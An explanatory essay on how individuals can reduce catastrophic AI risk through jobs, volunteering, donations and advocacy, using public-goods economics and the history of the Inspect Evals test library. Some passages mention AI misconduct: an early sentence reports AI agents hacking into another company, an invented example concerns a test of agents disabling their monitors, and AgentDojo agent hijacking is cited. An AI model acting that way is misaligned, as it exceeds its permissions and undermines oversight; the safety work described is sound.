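# What one person can do about the risks of advanced AI, and whether it makes a difference

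## What can one person do about the risks of advanced AI?

Advanced AI means systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Some people who build these systems, and many who study them, think they could cause an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a lasting loss of human control or potential, either on their own or through human misuse. Someone who takes that possibility seriously but runs neither a government nor an AI company can respond in roughly five ways. They can take a job relevant to the problem, contribute to public research in their spare time, give money, act politically or, if they already work for an AI company, refuse work and speak out. People disagree about whether any of this makes a difference.

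### What people fear, and how likely they think it is

In the usual account, companies give AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) goals and access to computer systems, and an agent may reach its goal by dangerous or illegal means. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a small real case from the summer of 2026, when some 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The fear is of far more capable agents that people can no longer switch off. Another fear is that a person or an AI system could use AI-designed biology to start a pandemic.

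Estimates of the probability differ widely. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at six leading venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, only a tenth of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented among the 1,580 whose answers counted.

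The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction alone within a decade above 10%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he considers extinction the most likely outcome (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody can test such claims. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, argues there that making a working pathogen takes so many exact steps in the right order that an attempt would more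 likely fail than succeed.

Some of this spread comes from differences in the questions, which ask about different events (mass death or permanent loss of control) and different deadlines (a decade or 2100). The rest is real disagreement, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes that could settle it.

### Five routes

One person can **take a job** working on these risks. The options include technical research, policy, security, communications and operations, which covers the hiring, accounts and management that keep an organisation running. Benjamin Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone in an interview recorded in May 2026 for 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded. She studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, then moved into AI ethics and policy and came to head the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term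 Resilience, a British think tank. Her story illustrates one route into the field, but Todd tells it in a book that encourages such moves, so it doesn't show how likely others are to succeed.

One person can contribute to public research on AI safety in their spare time, even in very small ways. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) came with a public dataset of organisations in the field. A reader noticed that it listed Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese agreed to delete the duplicate. This took the reader a few minutes and gave everyone who used the revised dataset slightly more accurate figures. Larger contributions include reviewing the literature and testing AI models.

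**Money.** Todd's example of an organisation that could use donations is METR, which measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete. He reports that its staff described about 30 projects worth doing but had capacity for only one or two in the next quarter. Donations would pay for computing power and for technical staff who could earn far more at an AI company. He adds that METR is not the best donation he knows of. His account also implies that METR is short of staff, so the value of a further donation depends on whether it can find people to hire.

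**Political action.** A person can ask a legislator to require testing of new models, or march with Pause AI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development. Such campaigners hope to influence legislation like California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed but the governor vetoed. Some AI researchers sympathise with them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

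**Refusing work or speaking out.** In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were racing to build systems they could not fully control. Politicians and major news organisations responded within days. Hubinger publicly backed the warning while working at Anthropic, so a person can speak out without resigning. Few people are in a position to resign from an AI company or speak out from inside one.

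### Who recommends what

In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd puts changing jobs first. Those who don't want to do that now can advocate, donate, help others enter the field or build skills for a later move. He also wants better legal protection for whistleblowers, though he doesn't list resigning among the things an individual can do. In the interview, he again expects changing careers to do the most good, and for everyone else he discusses donating, then spreading ideas, then building political support. He says that people who think AI is the most pressing problem but give to a malaria charity are probably being inconsistent.

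This is broader than his organisation's earlier advice. 80,000 Hours' *Practical steps to take now that AI risk is mainstream*, from 2023, recommended technical research, information security, government posts and, with care, other jobs at AI companies. Its author guessed that fewer than half of readers should work on AI risk. By 2026 Todd was reporting that many organisations 80,000 Hours had surveyed named operations as their worst shortage, and he was asking for lawyers, historians and economists.

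Technical research still requires strong qualifications. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* lists three groups already suited to it: strong software engineers, who could apply immediately for roles running experiments; people who could get into a top-ten doctoral programme in machine learning; and people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

The guides disagree about how long the move takes. Todd describes a routine that he says has worked in a matter of months:

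1. Read the basic texts and take an introductory course.
2. Choose a broad type of work, then ask people at the organisations that do it what would make you the best candidate in three months' time.
3. Apply widely, both for jobs and for fellowships, which are programmes of weeks or months that train newcomers under a mentor.
4. Produce one piece of real work to show employers.

Anyone who gets no offer should spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, and Todd concedes that many of the jobs have many applicants per place. *how to be an ai safety research engineer* tells readers to expect about a year of study and job hunting, and to check first that they can afford it. It also says that jobs come through people more often than through job boards, whereas Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd, calls the 80,000 Hours job board a great place to start. Todd bases his "months" on successful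 cases he has seen and doesn't count how many people tried, so someone with rent to pay has reason to plan on about a year.

Todd thinks age matters too. He guesses that a person with ten years in government might have 10 or even 100 times the influence of a new graduate. A student may therefore do better to prepare for the decisive years to come in the 2030s, even at the risk of being too late, while someone already established can concentrate on the next few years.

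Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, disagrees more sharply. He would put the next person or dollar into advocacy, meaning talking to policymakers and drafting laws, ahead of technical or policy research. He argues that research reduces risk only if governments and companies adopt its results, and that few people work on getting them adopted. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. He also thinks research takes too long to help if powerful AI is less than a decade away.

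McAleese's data also suggest that advocacy is scarce. Of the 489 staff in his table of non-technical organisations, 79, or about one in six, work at organisations he labels as advocacy. But scarce work isn't necessarily effective, and Dickens says that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, for reasons he doesn't understand. He spent three months on the review and has no background in policy. Dickens chose to give strong recommendations that depend on contestable beliefs, while Todd looks for measures that seem helpful, or at least harmless, from many points of view. This explains much of the difference in their advice.

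### How many people already do this work

McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 300 full-time technical workers and 100 full-time non-technical workers in 2022, and about 600 and 500 in 2025. Technical work is safety research, which aims to make advanced AI behave as intended or to limit the harm it can do. Non-technical work covers policy, governance and advocacy.

He listed every organisation he could find, looked at its staff page, LinkedIn profile and published work, and then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of people. The largest technical entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 and Anthropic with 40.

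Several readers thought the totals were too low. One was surprised by the small figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another put DeepMind's safety team at over 40, where the table has 30. McAleese accepted that he could be missing company staff who work on safety part-time. A third reader pointed out that the new dataset had also raised the figures for past years, with the count of technical researchers in 2016 rising from fewer than 50 to more than 100. If McAleese keeps finding people who had been there all along, the reader reasoned, the true current figure is probably 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. But McAleese had also changed his model to count each organisation's present staff from the day it was founded, which weakens that inference because this change alone inflates the figures for early years.

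The same assumption makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese's fitted curve shows technical safety staff growing by 21% a year, while Todd estimates that the whole AI research workforce is growing by 30 to 40% a year. The curve is too rough to establish that safety's share of AI research is shrinking, though the two figures together imply it.

McAleese's count is still the newest with a published method. Todd wrote in 2026 that "thousands" of people work full time on his priorities and more than 100,000 on speeding AI up. He gives no source, and his priorities include pandemic defence and computer security, so his "thousands" figure does not show that McAleese's field has grown. With McAleese's 1,100 instead, about 90 people would be speeding AI up for each one working on safety.

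### A volunteer and her test

Arguments about individual effort use a few terms from economics and decision theory, and one invented example can illustrate them all. A volunteer spends 200 hours writing a test of whether an AI agent will switch off the software monitoring it when that software interferes with its task. She puts the code online for anyone to use.

Her test is a *public good* because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. It becomes part of the *research commons*, which consists of the papers, code, datasets, tests and models that anyone may use, and the people and rules that maintain them. A company that runs the test on its own models without paying for it or helping to repair it is *free riding*.

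Suppose existing tests already catch 90 of the 100 known ways for an agent to escape monitoring. Her test catches 40, but existing tests already caught 38 of those. Her *marginal contribution*, what she adds to the existing tests, is the other two. Now suppose another team would have published a test for the same two three months later. Her *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had she not acted, which here is three months in which developers could catch two more ways to escape. *Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work as well and as soon, and hers is high.

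She couldn't have known any of this when she began, so she would have had to reason from probabilities. *Expected value* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Say there is a 90% chance that nobody uses the test, a 9% chance that one company adopts it and saves 1,000 hours of other people's work, and a 1% chance that it becomes standard and saves 50,000:

0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 50,000 = 590 hours

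The total of 590 hours is nearly three times the 200 she put in, but 500 of those hours come from the 1% case, the number she has least reason to trust. If there is also an 80% chance, whichever outcome follows, that somebody else would have released an equally good test at the same time, only a fifth of the total is due to her. That is 118 hours, fewer than she worked.

A donor or a campaigner could make the same estimate and would face the same unknowns. How much does one more contribution lower the risk when thousands of people may already be at work? Would someone else have made it anyway? If it changes the chance of catastrophe by too little ever to detect, is that still a reason to act? Will AI systems soon write such tests better than people do? Could a published test do harm by helping a developer train a model that passes it but remains dangerous? Do the people who decide how AI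 is built and released change their decisions because of anything an outsider does?

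## Why is too little safety research done, and how do single contributions add up?

Suppose a piece of safety research costs 10 and would be worth 3 to each of ten AI firms. Together the firms would gain 30 from it, which is 20 more than it costs, but a firm that paid for it alone would spend 10 to gain 3. So each firm does better by waiting for another to pay, and if they all wait, nobody does the research.

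The ten firms could split the cost, paying 1 each, and every firm would come out 2 ahead. But a firm that refused while the other nine paid would come out 3 ahead, so each has a reason to refuse. The deal holds only if the nine really would cancel the project when one refuses, or if someone, such as a government, can make all ten pay.

Economists call this underprovision, meaning that people supply less of a public good than they would all prefer to have. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) describes an exception called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it whatever the others do. If one of the ten firms gained 12 instead of 3, it would buy the research and the other nine would benefit for free. Even then, the group would get too little research. A second project that cost 10 and was worth 8 to that firm and 2 to each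 of the others would be worth 26 in all, but nobody would pay for it.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies Olson's idea to states. A great power might enforce safety standards for its own sake and protect everyone else in the process. The paper adds that great powers acting separately could also drive each other to race, which would undo some of the benefit.

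Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, makes a similar argument about human survival in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). If one country pays to lower the risk of extinction, every country is safer, so each government can hope that others will pay. Future generations have the most to lose, but they can't vote or buy insurance. Leigh thinks the same problem affects how much attention voters give these risks, because one voter has so little influence over them that studying them brings almost no personal benefit.

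Leigh cites a 2025 model by the economist Charles Jones of how much to spend on reducing AI's threat to human survival. In some versions, it is worth spending 1% of GDP a year even if future generations are given no weight. In the main version, the figure is above 8%. US GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so 1% would be about $300 billion a year. McAleese's 1,100 safety workers would cost $1.1 billion a year if each cost $1 million, which is probably too high. Even if Jones's figure were a hundred times too large, it would still support more spending. But any such figure depends on how much money can lower the risk, which nobody has measured.

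### Firms' own reasons to pay

For much safety work, a single firm gains enough to pay for it alone, contrary to the assumption in the ten-firm example. Customers won't buy a model that deletes their files, and a company loses its own property if thieves copy its model. McAleese's count of safety staff includes people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so firms do pay for some safety research.

However, a firm's own losses may be a tiny part of the harm. Imagine that a firm worth $100 billion could cause a disaster costing the world $10 trillion, and that a $1 billion safety measure would lower the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. The measure would save the world $10 billion on average, but it would save the firm at most $100 million, because the firm can't lose more than it is worth. A firm that considered only its own money would not buy it. Leigh argues more generally that spending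 on capabilities brings private gains while spending on safety brings "largely social gains". His argument is theoretical, and he doesn't measure what firms spend.

Firms that fund safety research for their own benefit may also keep the results to themselves. If each of the ten firms gained 12 from the research and did it in secret, they would spend 100 in total on work that one of them could have done for 10 and shared. A smaller firm that couldn't afford the 10 would go without.

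Firms therefore have their own reasons to do much of the work that makes a product reliable or protects their property. They have much less reason to work on preventing harm to outsiders, who would be most of the people hurt by an AI catastrophe.

### Which parts of safety are public goods?

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues tried to sort out which parts of AI safety are public goods. A low risk of catastrophe is one, because everyone benefits from it and nobody can be excluded. Only some of the things needed to achieve it are public goods too. Developers anywhere can copy an open-source test, a safety protocol or a procedure for responding to incidents without making the original less useful. The volunteer's test is one example. Computing power, research money and specialist staff don't qualify, because one team's use of them leaves less for others. Firms can also withhold what they learn,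 though Blomquist and colleagues expect safety knowledge to spread eventually, since AI researchers have usually published openly.

Safety work that also makes AI more capable is harder to classify. The paper counts monitoring tools, access controls and shutdown mechanisms as clearly separable from capabilities research. It treats reliability improvements as entangled with capabilities research, and also much technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Evaluation methods can fall into either group, depending on whether they need sophisticated AI reasoning to work. A state may keep entangled work secret to stay ahead of a rival, even though sharing it would make everyone safer.

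Blomquist and colleagues also see risks in calling safety a global public good. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the leading developers may feel less responsible for it. If firms expect to have to share what they discover, they may pay for less research. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their development. The paper recommends no particular policy and doesn't estimate how much safety research is missing.

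### When one person gives, others may give less

A newcomer to an underprovided cause may add less to the total than she contributes. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) gives a reason to expect this. In its model, each person divides an income between private spending and gifts to a public good. People care only about their own spending and the total amount of the good, whoever pays for it. In equilibrium, nobody wants to change their gift, given what the others give.

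Take two donors with incomes of 30, and suppose each tries to maximise her private spending multiplied by the total given. The best gift for each is then half the difference between her income and what everyone else gives:

gift = (30 − others' gifts) ÷ 2

Each gives 10, for a total of 20. Both would be better off if each gave 15, but neither has a reason to raise her gift first. Then a third donor joins with the same income and tastes. Once everyone has adjusted, each gives 7.5 and the total is 22.5. The newcomer gives 7.5 but raises the total by only 2.5, because the other two each give 2.5 less than before. Economists call this *crowding out*.

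Taxes can have an even smaller effect. If a government takes 3 from each of the two original donors and spends the 6 on the same good, each cuts her gift from 10 to 7 and the total stays at 20. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this complete crowding out among the results that surprised economists at the time. But *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) explains that the total stays unchanged only if the money moves among people who already give and who all keep giving. If the 6 came from someone who had never given, the total in the example would rise to 22.

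Faias and colleagues also report that the model implies only the richest person in a large group gives anything. Real charities have many small donors, so the model must be leaving something out. It may be what economists call *warm glow*, the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, which someone else's gift can't replace. Donors may also know little about each other. Barbieri and Malueg extended the model to people with private information and found that crowding out could be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one.

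Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, tested the warm-glow explanation with the American Red Cross. They matched each participant with a child whose home had suffered a fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum towards books for the child, and the participant could add to it. Nobody else gave, so the participant decided the child's total. When the foundation gave little, crowding out was almost complete, meaning that participants gave almost a dollar less for each extra dollar from the foundation. When it gave a lot, crowding out was only partial. This fits donors who care about both the child and the satisfaction of giving. Once a child has plenty of books, another book matters less, so the satisfaction makes up more of the reason to give.

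Earlier laboratory experiments found anything from no crowding out to complete crowding out. In one that Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues describe, some people had $18 and could give to someone with $2, while others had $15 and could give to someone with $5. If people cared only about the final split, those who gave at least $3 in the first case would give exactly $3 less in the second. They gave about $2.20 less, so 74% of the recipient's extra $3 was crowded out.

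Government support seems to displace private donations less outside the laboratory. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a meta-analysis, found that an extra dollar of government support goes with 64 cents less in private donations in experiments, but 6 cents more in other data. Part of this gap may arise because governments and donors respond to the same events. After a natural disaster, for example, both give more to the Red Cross, so it can look as if grants attract donations.

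James Andreoni and Abigail Payne tried to allow for that bias. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, a summary of their work by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that private donations to more than 8,000 American charities fell by about 75% of the value of government grants. Most of the fall came from charities that cut back their fundraising once they had the grant. In Canada, total private donations fell by close to the full value of the grants, yet people who gave directly gave more, perhaps because they took a grant as a sign of quality. With Sarah Smith, Andreoni and Payne also compared British charities that won National Lottery grants with charities that applied and lost. The grants raised the winners' total income, and small charities showed the strongest signs that a grant attracted other money.

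IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that, outside the laboratory, government spending rarely crowds out much volunteering or giving. But it cites one study of 24 OECD countries in which people became less likely to volunteer as public social spending rose.

None of these studies is about AI safety, and most of them measure the effect of government funding, which may differ from the effect of one more volunteer. They also mostly measure donations to a particular charity. If a donor hears that METR has found other funding and gives to a different safety organisation instead, the money still supports safety research. Crowding out matters more for safety research if the donor spends the money on something unrelated, or if METR stops looking for funds while it still has good projects to pay for.

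### Sum, weakest link and best shot

So far, each contribution has counted towards a total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that efforts can combine in other ways. Under what he called the *weakest-link* rule, everyone gets only as much of a good as the smallest contribution provides. For example, a sea wall that several landowners build in sections protects them only up to the height of the lowest section. Under the *best-shot* rule, only the largest contribution counts. If several countries try to deflect an asteroid, one success is enough.

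Suppose three groups make efforts of 1, 2 and 9. The table shows what everyone gets under each rule, and what changes when one group adds a single unit.

| Efforts | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 9 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 9 | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| 1, 3, 9 | 13 | 1 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Under the sum rule, it doesn't matter who adds the unit. Under the weakest-link rule, only the group at 1 can improve the result, and once it reaches 2, a further unit does nothing until the second group also improves. Under the best-shot rule, only a unit from the leading group improves the result.

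If a newcomer starts a separate fourth effort, one unit from her still raises the sum to 13. Under the best-shot rule, she changes nothing until her effort passes 9. Under the weakest-link rule, a new effort cannot raise the minimum, and one weaker than the rest lowers it, so she can help only by strengthening an existing effort.

The rules also affect how tempting it is to free ride. If the good depends on the weakest link, a person who slacks may lower what she herself gets, but if it depends on the best shot, she can leave the work to whoever is likely to do it best. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. They found, as the theory predicts, that people free ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

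### Which rule fits which safety work?

In interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model, single contributions come closest to adding up. One researcher explains how a model stores a fact, another how it recognises a false statement, and later researchers can use both results. A newcomer can add something without being the best in the field, but her work counts for less the more it repeats what others have done, as most of the volunteer's test did.

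Lab security is closer to a weakest-link problem. If three companies hold similar models and protect them at levels 1, 2 and 9, a thief will target the company at level 1. A security engineer might therefore help prevent the theft by joining that company, but not by joining the best-protected one. The rule fits less well if the best-protected company also has a much more capable model, because the thief may try that company anyway, and any improvement in its security then helps. Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link rule to countries. They suggest basic safety monitoring wherever companies develop or use AI, because unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone, much as a disease that one country fails to detect can spread to others.

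A decisive alignment method would be a best-shot public good. If one team found a reliable way to make very capable AI systems do what people intend, and published it, other teams could copy it, and a second method that worked less well would add little. Blomquist and colleagues put formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified) in this category, and suggest concentrating resources on key technical problems of this kind. That gives a newcomer a reason to join a leading team.

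But nobody knows beforehand which attempt will succeed, so outsiders have a better chance than the table implies. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of finding the method, independently of the others. The chance that at least one team finds it is 10% with one team, 19% with two and 65% with ten. An eleventh team adds about 3.5 percentage points. If the first ten all make the same mistaken assumption, the eleventh adds much less unless it tries something different. So a newcomer who can't get into a leading team may do more good with an approach nobody else is pursuing than with a weaker copy of a popular one.

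Even a decisive method would reduce the risk only where developers used it. Finding the method is a best-shot problem, but getting it adopted is closer to a weakest-link problem. If only two of three firms use it, the third firm's systems stay as dangerous as before. Dickens's case for advocacy depends on this adoption step. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may move to countries with looser rules, so a law in one country might not be enough. Someone with no chance of discovering the method could still help persuade the third firm to use it, or help write rules that require the firm to do so.

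## What does the research commons produce, and who keeps it going?

For a volunteer's test to contribute fully to the research commons, other people have to find it online, check that it measures what it should, run it on their own systems and repair it when the software around it changes. The history of Inspect Evals, a public library of tests for AI models, illustrates how much work this takes.

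### How a test gets from a volunteer to a government

In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models and scoring the results. The same year, AISI worked with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute to start Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests for Inspect. The tests cover a range of subjects, including hacking skill, scientific knowledge and how well a model's safeguards work.

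Contributors didn't usually invent a test. The maintainers wanted established ones, so a contributor took a test from a published paper and rewrote it to run on Inspect. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how this worked in the library's first eight months. Some people contributed on their own. Others joined five-week groups of 5 to 10 engineers under one project manager, and went through the same steps:

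1. Spend a week learning the system.
2. Write a plan that covers what the test measures, how it scores answers and how to verify it. The manager and another volunteer review the plan.
3. Write a draft of the code, which they also review.
4. Submit the finished code with a report on the results.

Software then checked that the code worked. Reviewers read the logs to make sure a model or a person could complete the tasks, since a broken tool can make a capable model look weak. They also ran leading models on part of the test and compared the scores with the published ones. If the gap was more than 5%, somebody had to find out why. Gaps this large were fairly common, because the original researchers hadn't published their exact settings.

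The library had more than 70 tests by July 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself, according to UK AISI's June 2026 post *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

Other organisations use Inspect heavily. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, dropped its own testing software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR built its testing platform on Inspect. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an agent that comes with Inspect when it tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model.

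Evidence about the library of tests is thinner. In a funding proposal from autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact quotes Michael Schmatz of AISI, who says that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking skill, on code from Inspect Evals. Other AISI staff quoted in the proposal say they use the library to try out ideas about new models and to keep their experiments consistent. Arcadia asked users for these statements to support the proposal, so they probably come from the most satisfied users. But governments do use public tests of this kind. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that paid for several of them, reports that the British and American institutes used Cybench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. These sources don't show whether any result made a developer delay or change a model.

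The library is also less reliable as a record of past results than as a set of tools. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) examined 124 of its tests and found that for 110 of them, the accompanying material wasn't enough to reconstruct an earlier published result. Most often, nobody had attached the evidence to a particular result, or the scores needed for a comparison were missing. People can still run these tests, but a new run produces new answers and can't confirm the old ones.

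Where Qin and Tong could reconstruct a result, the ranking sometimes depended on the way of counting. AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can hijack an AI agent. By the published method, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o mini. Another way of counting the same attacks, which Qin and Tong class as disputed, gives 32.0% and 19.7%, reversing the order of the two models. Claude 3.5 did best either way. So a volunteer who saves a run's full log and scoring rules gives later researchers something that most of the library lacks.

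### EleutherAI and Neuronpedia

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It is now a nonprofit research institute with 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It reports more than 200 papers and more than 100 million downloads of its models.

Much of the work in the research commons isn't safety research. EleutherAI has trained large language models and publishes software that helps others train their own. But some of its models are useful for safety research in a way commercial ones aren't. It released its Pythia models with copies saved at different stages of training and a record of the order of their training data, so researchers can study when a behaviour appears and what preceded it.

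People on the server make little distinction between staff and volunteers, though EleutherAI asks those who have come to learn about AI research mainly to watch. In August 2025 it ran a volunteer research programme, without a budget, to give newcomers a way to take part. EleutherAI expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. It accepted 142 people, of whom 99 were still active at the end, and ten of the twelve projects continued past the first week. The programme led to at least four workshop papers, and most of the participants who worked on them had not published before.

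Only one of those four papers, on reducing false statements by language models, is close to safety research. The others cover piano music, audio compression and how AI models handle spatial relations in images. The projects also produced a Python package and a website, and more papers were still under review. The programme did well at training people for almost no money, but it produced much less safety research than one might expect from 99 active participants.

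Much of the material on Neuronpedia, a website for examining what happens inside AI models, comes from companies. In May 2025 Anthropic released software that traces some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, and Neuronpedia hosts a version that anyone can explore. Neuronpedia now offers more than five terabytes of data, including releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Fudan University in China. The nonprofit behind it, Decode, takes donations and lets anyone copy and change its code and data.

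A student can therefore study results that would have cost too much to produce alone. This resembles what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from a shared good to pay for it alone. Here the companies pay, so they also decide much of what the student can study.

### Which work can volunteers share?

In 2002 the legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued that large numbers of people can produce information together without a company to direct them or a market to set prices. Open-source software is the standard example. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises his conditions: the work must split into separate parts of different sizes, including very small ones, and combining them must take little effort.

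A library of tests seems ideal for individual contributors because one person can write a test of hacking skill while another writes a test of chemistry knowledge, without coordinating. The tasks also range from reporting a bug, which may take minutes, to spending five weeks rewriting a test.

In practice the parts weren't fully separate, because all the tests were in one package and relied on some of the same outside software. An update that one test needed could break another. When Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and data, released a new version of its software, some tests stopped working.

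Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains why the maintainers gave up on a single package. Careful checks on every submission made contributing too much work, and the maintainers couldn't keep them up as the library grew. Since 8 May 2026, contributors have kept new tests in their own repositories and submitted a short file that points to them. To list a test this way, they must meet four technical requirements.

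Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then checks whether the test runs, is accurately described and is secure. According to Inspect Evals, a failed check blocks the listing until the contributor fixes the problem or a maintainer waives it. Most of the quality checks only give users information.

The volunteer from the earlier example might find this easier than the old system. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* says the maintainers generally don't accept an individual's own test that nobody else has published or adopted, unless there is strong evidence that it is credible and useful. But the four requirements for a listing are purely technical, and her test could meet them.

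The new system may create more work for users. Suppose a thorough check takes five hours and 20 organisations use a test. If the maintainers check it once for everyone, that takes five hours in total, rather than the 100 it would take for every organisation to check it separately. Users from AISI and CAISI who gave Arcadia feedback in 2025 were already repeating checks because they didn't trust some of the tests. The register can avoid some of this repetition by publishing the results of its own checks, but the maintainers describe its current checks as "fairly minimal".

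Other safety research meets Benkler's conditions to different degrees. Interpretability research meets them well because its findings tend to accumulate. A mathematical proof that a training method is safe is much harder to divide among many people, because finishing nine of its ten steps may prove nothing. A small team is better suited to that kind of work.

### A few people do the upkeep

By September 2025 Inspect Evals had more than 90 tests, and Arcadia maintained them under contract to AISI. Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteer groups. Arcadia had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of 3 full-time staff, up from 1.5. Arcadia got enough for 1.2, because of AISI's budget limits and a new requirement to include VAT.

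Contributors had already complained about slow replies, so the project had set deadlines, such as a first response to new code within three days. Arcadia estimated that meeting them more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineers' work, but it expected to have fewer than 45. It also wanted to keep some time free for important users, who sometimes needed an answer within about a day.

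Arcadia asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, to cover the funding gap from September to November. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from money he had available to distribute, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over. Several governments and research groups relied on the library, but individuals who had heard about the problem filled much of the gap.

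With the extra money, the budget for those three months was about £90,000, or £1,000 for each of the 90 tests. One more test would probably have cost less than that, since the managers' pay wouldn't have changed. But it would have cost something every year, even after its contributor left. A person who stays to review code and fix old tests may therefore add more than one who contributes a new test and moves on. Matt Fisher, for example, joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and has been the project's main senior engineer, under contract, since January 2025.

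Most users of open-source software never change it. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, counted 872 changes by 59 people to the LM Evaluation Harness, EleutherAI's program for testing language models. Users have made about 2,800 copies of the program, according to EleutherAI's page on GitHub, where programmers share code. That is nearly 50 copies for each contributor, though the two counts may come from different dates and some people copy a program in order to improve it. Contributors made about 15 changes each on average, but a few of them may have made most of the changes.

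### When machines write the submissions

AI coding agents have made code much easier to write, but a person still has to decide whether to trust it. Suppose a project's maintainers can review ten submissions a week. If ten arrive and eight are good, the project gains eight. Now suppose agents raise the number of submissions to 40 a week, of which 12 are good. If the maintainers can't tell which are good before reviewing them, they will find only about three in the ten they review, even though people are sending more good work than before.

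Automatic screening only partly solves this. If a program rejected half of the 28 bad submissions and none of the good ones, 26 would remain, and the maintainers would find between four and five good ones in ten reviews, on average. They could also favour people whose earlier work was good, but that would make it harder for newcomers to start.

Inspect Evals has used both methods. Its maintainers encourage people to use coding agents and think they currently work best together with a human. Their rules try to keep the person responsible:

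- A human must review and test all machine-written code before submitting it.
- An agent may open a submission only as a draft, which a human must check before asking for a review.
- People must write their own replies to human reviewers.
- Contributors may use AI to write the first description of a change, or to answer comments that carry an AI label.

A language model also gives each submission a first review. By Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the maintainers were accepting changes to the library's own code only from people they had approved in advance. They don't give a reason, so machine-written submissions may not be the cause. Anyone else can still report a mistake and upload the logs that demonstrate it, which requires having run the test.

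### Ostrom's rules for a lasting commons

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people will ruin any resource they share. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each extra cow brings its owner 10 units of benefit but destroys grass worth 20 units to the group. The herders share that loss equally, so the owner loses only 2 units and comes out 8 ahead. Each herder therefore keeps adding cows until the grass is gone.

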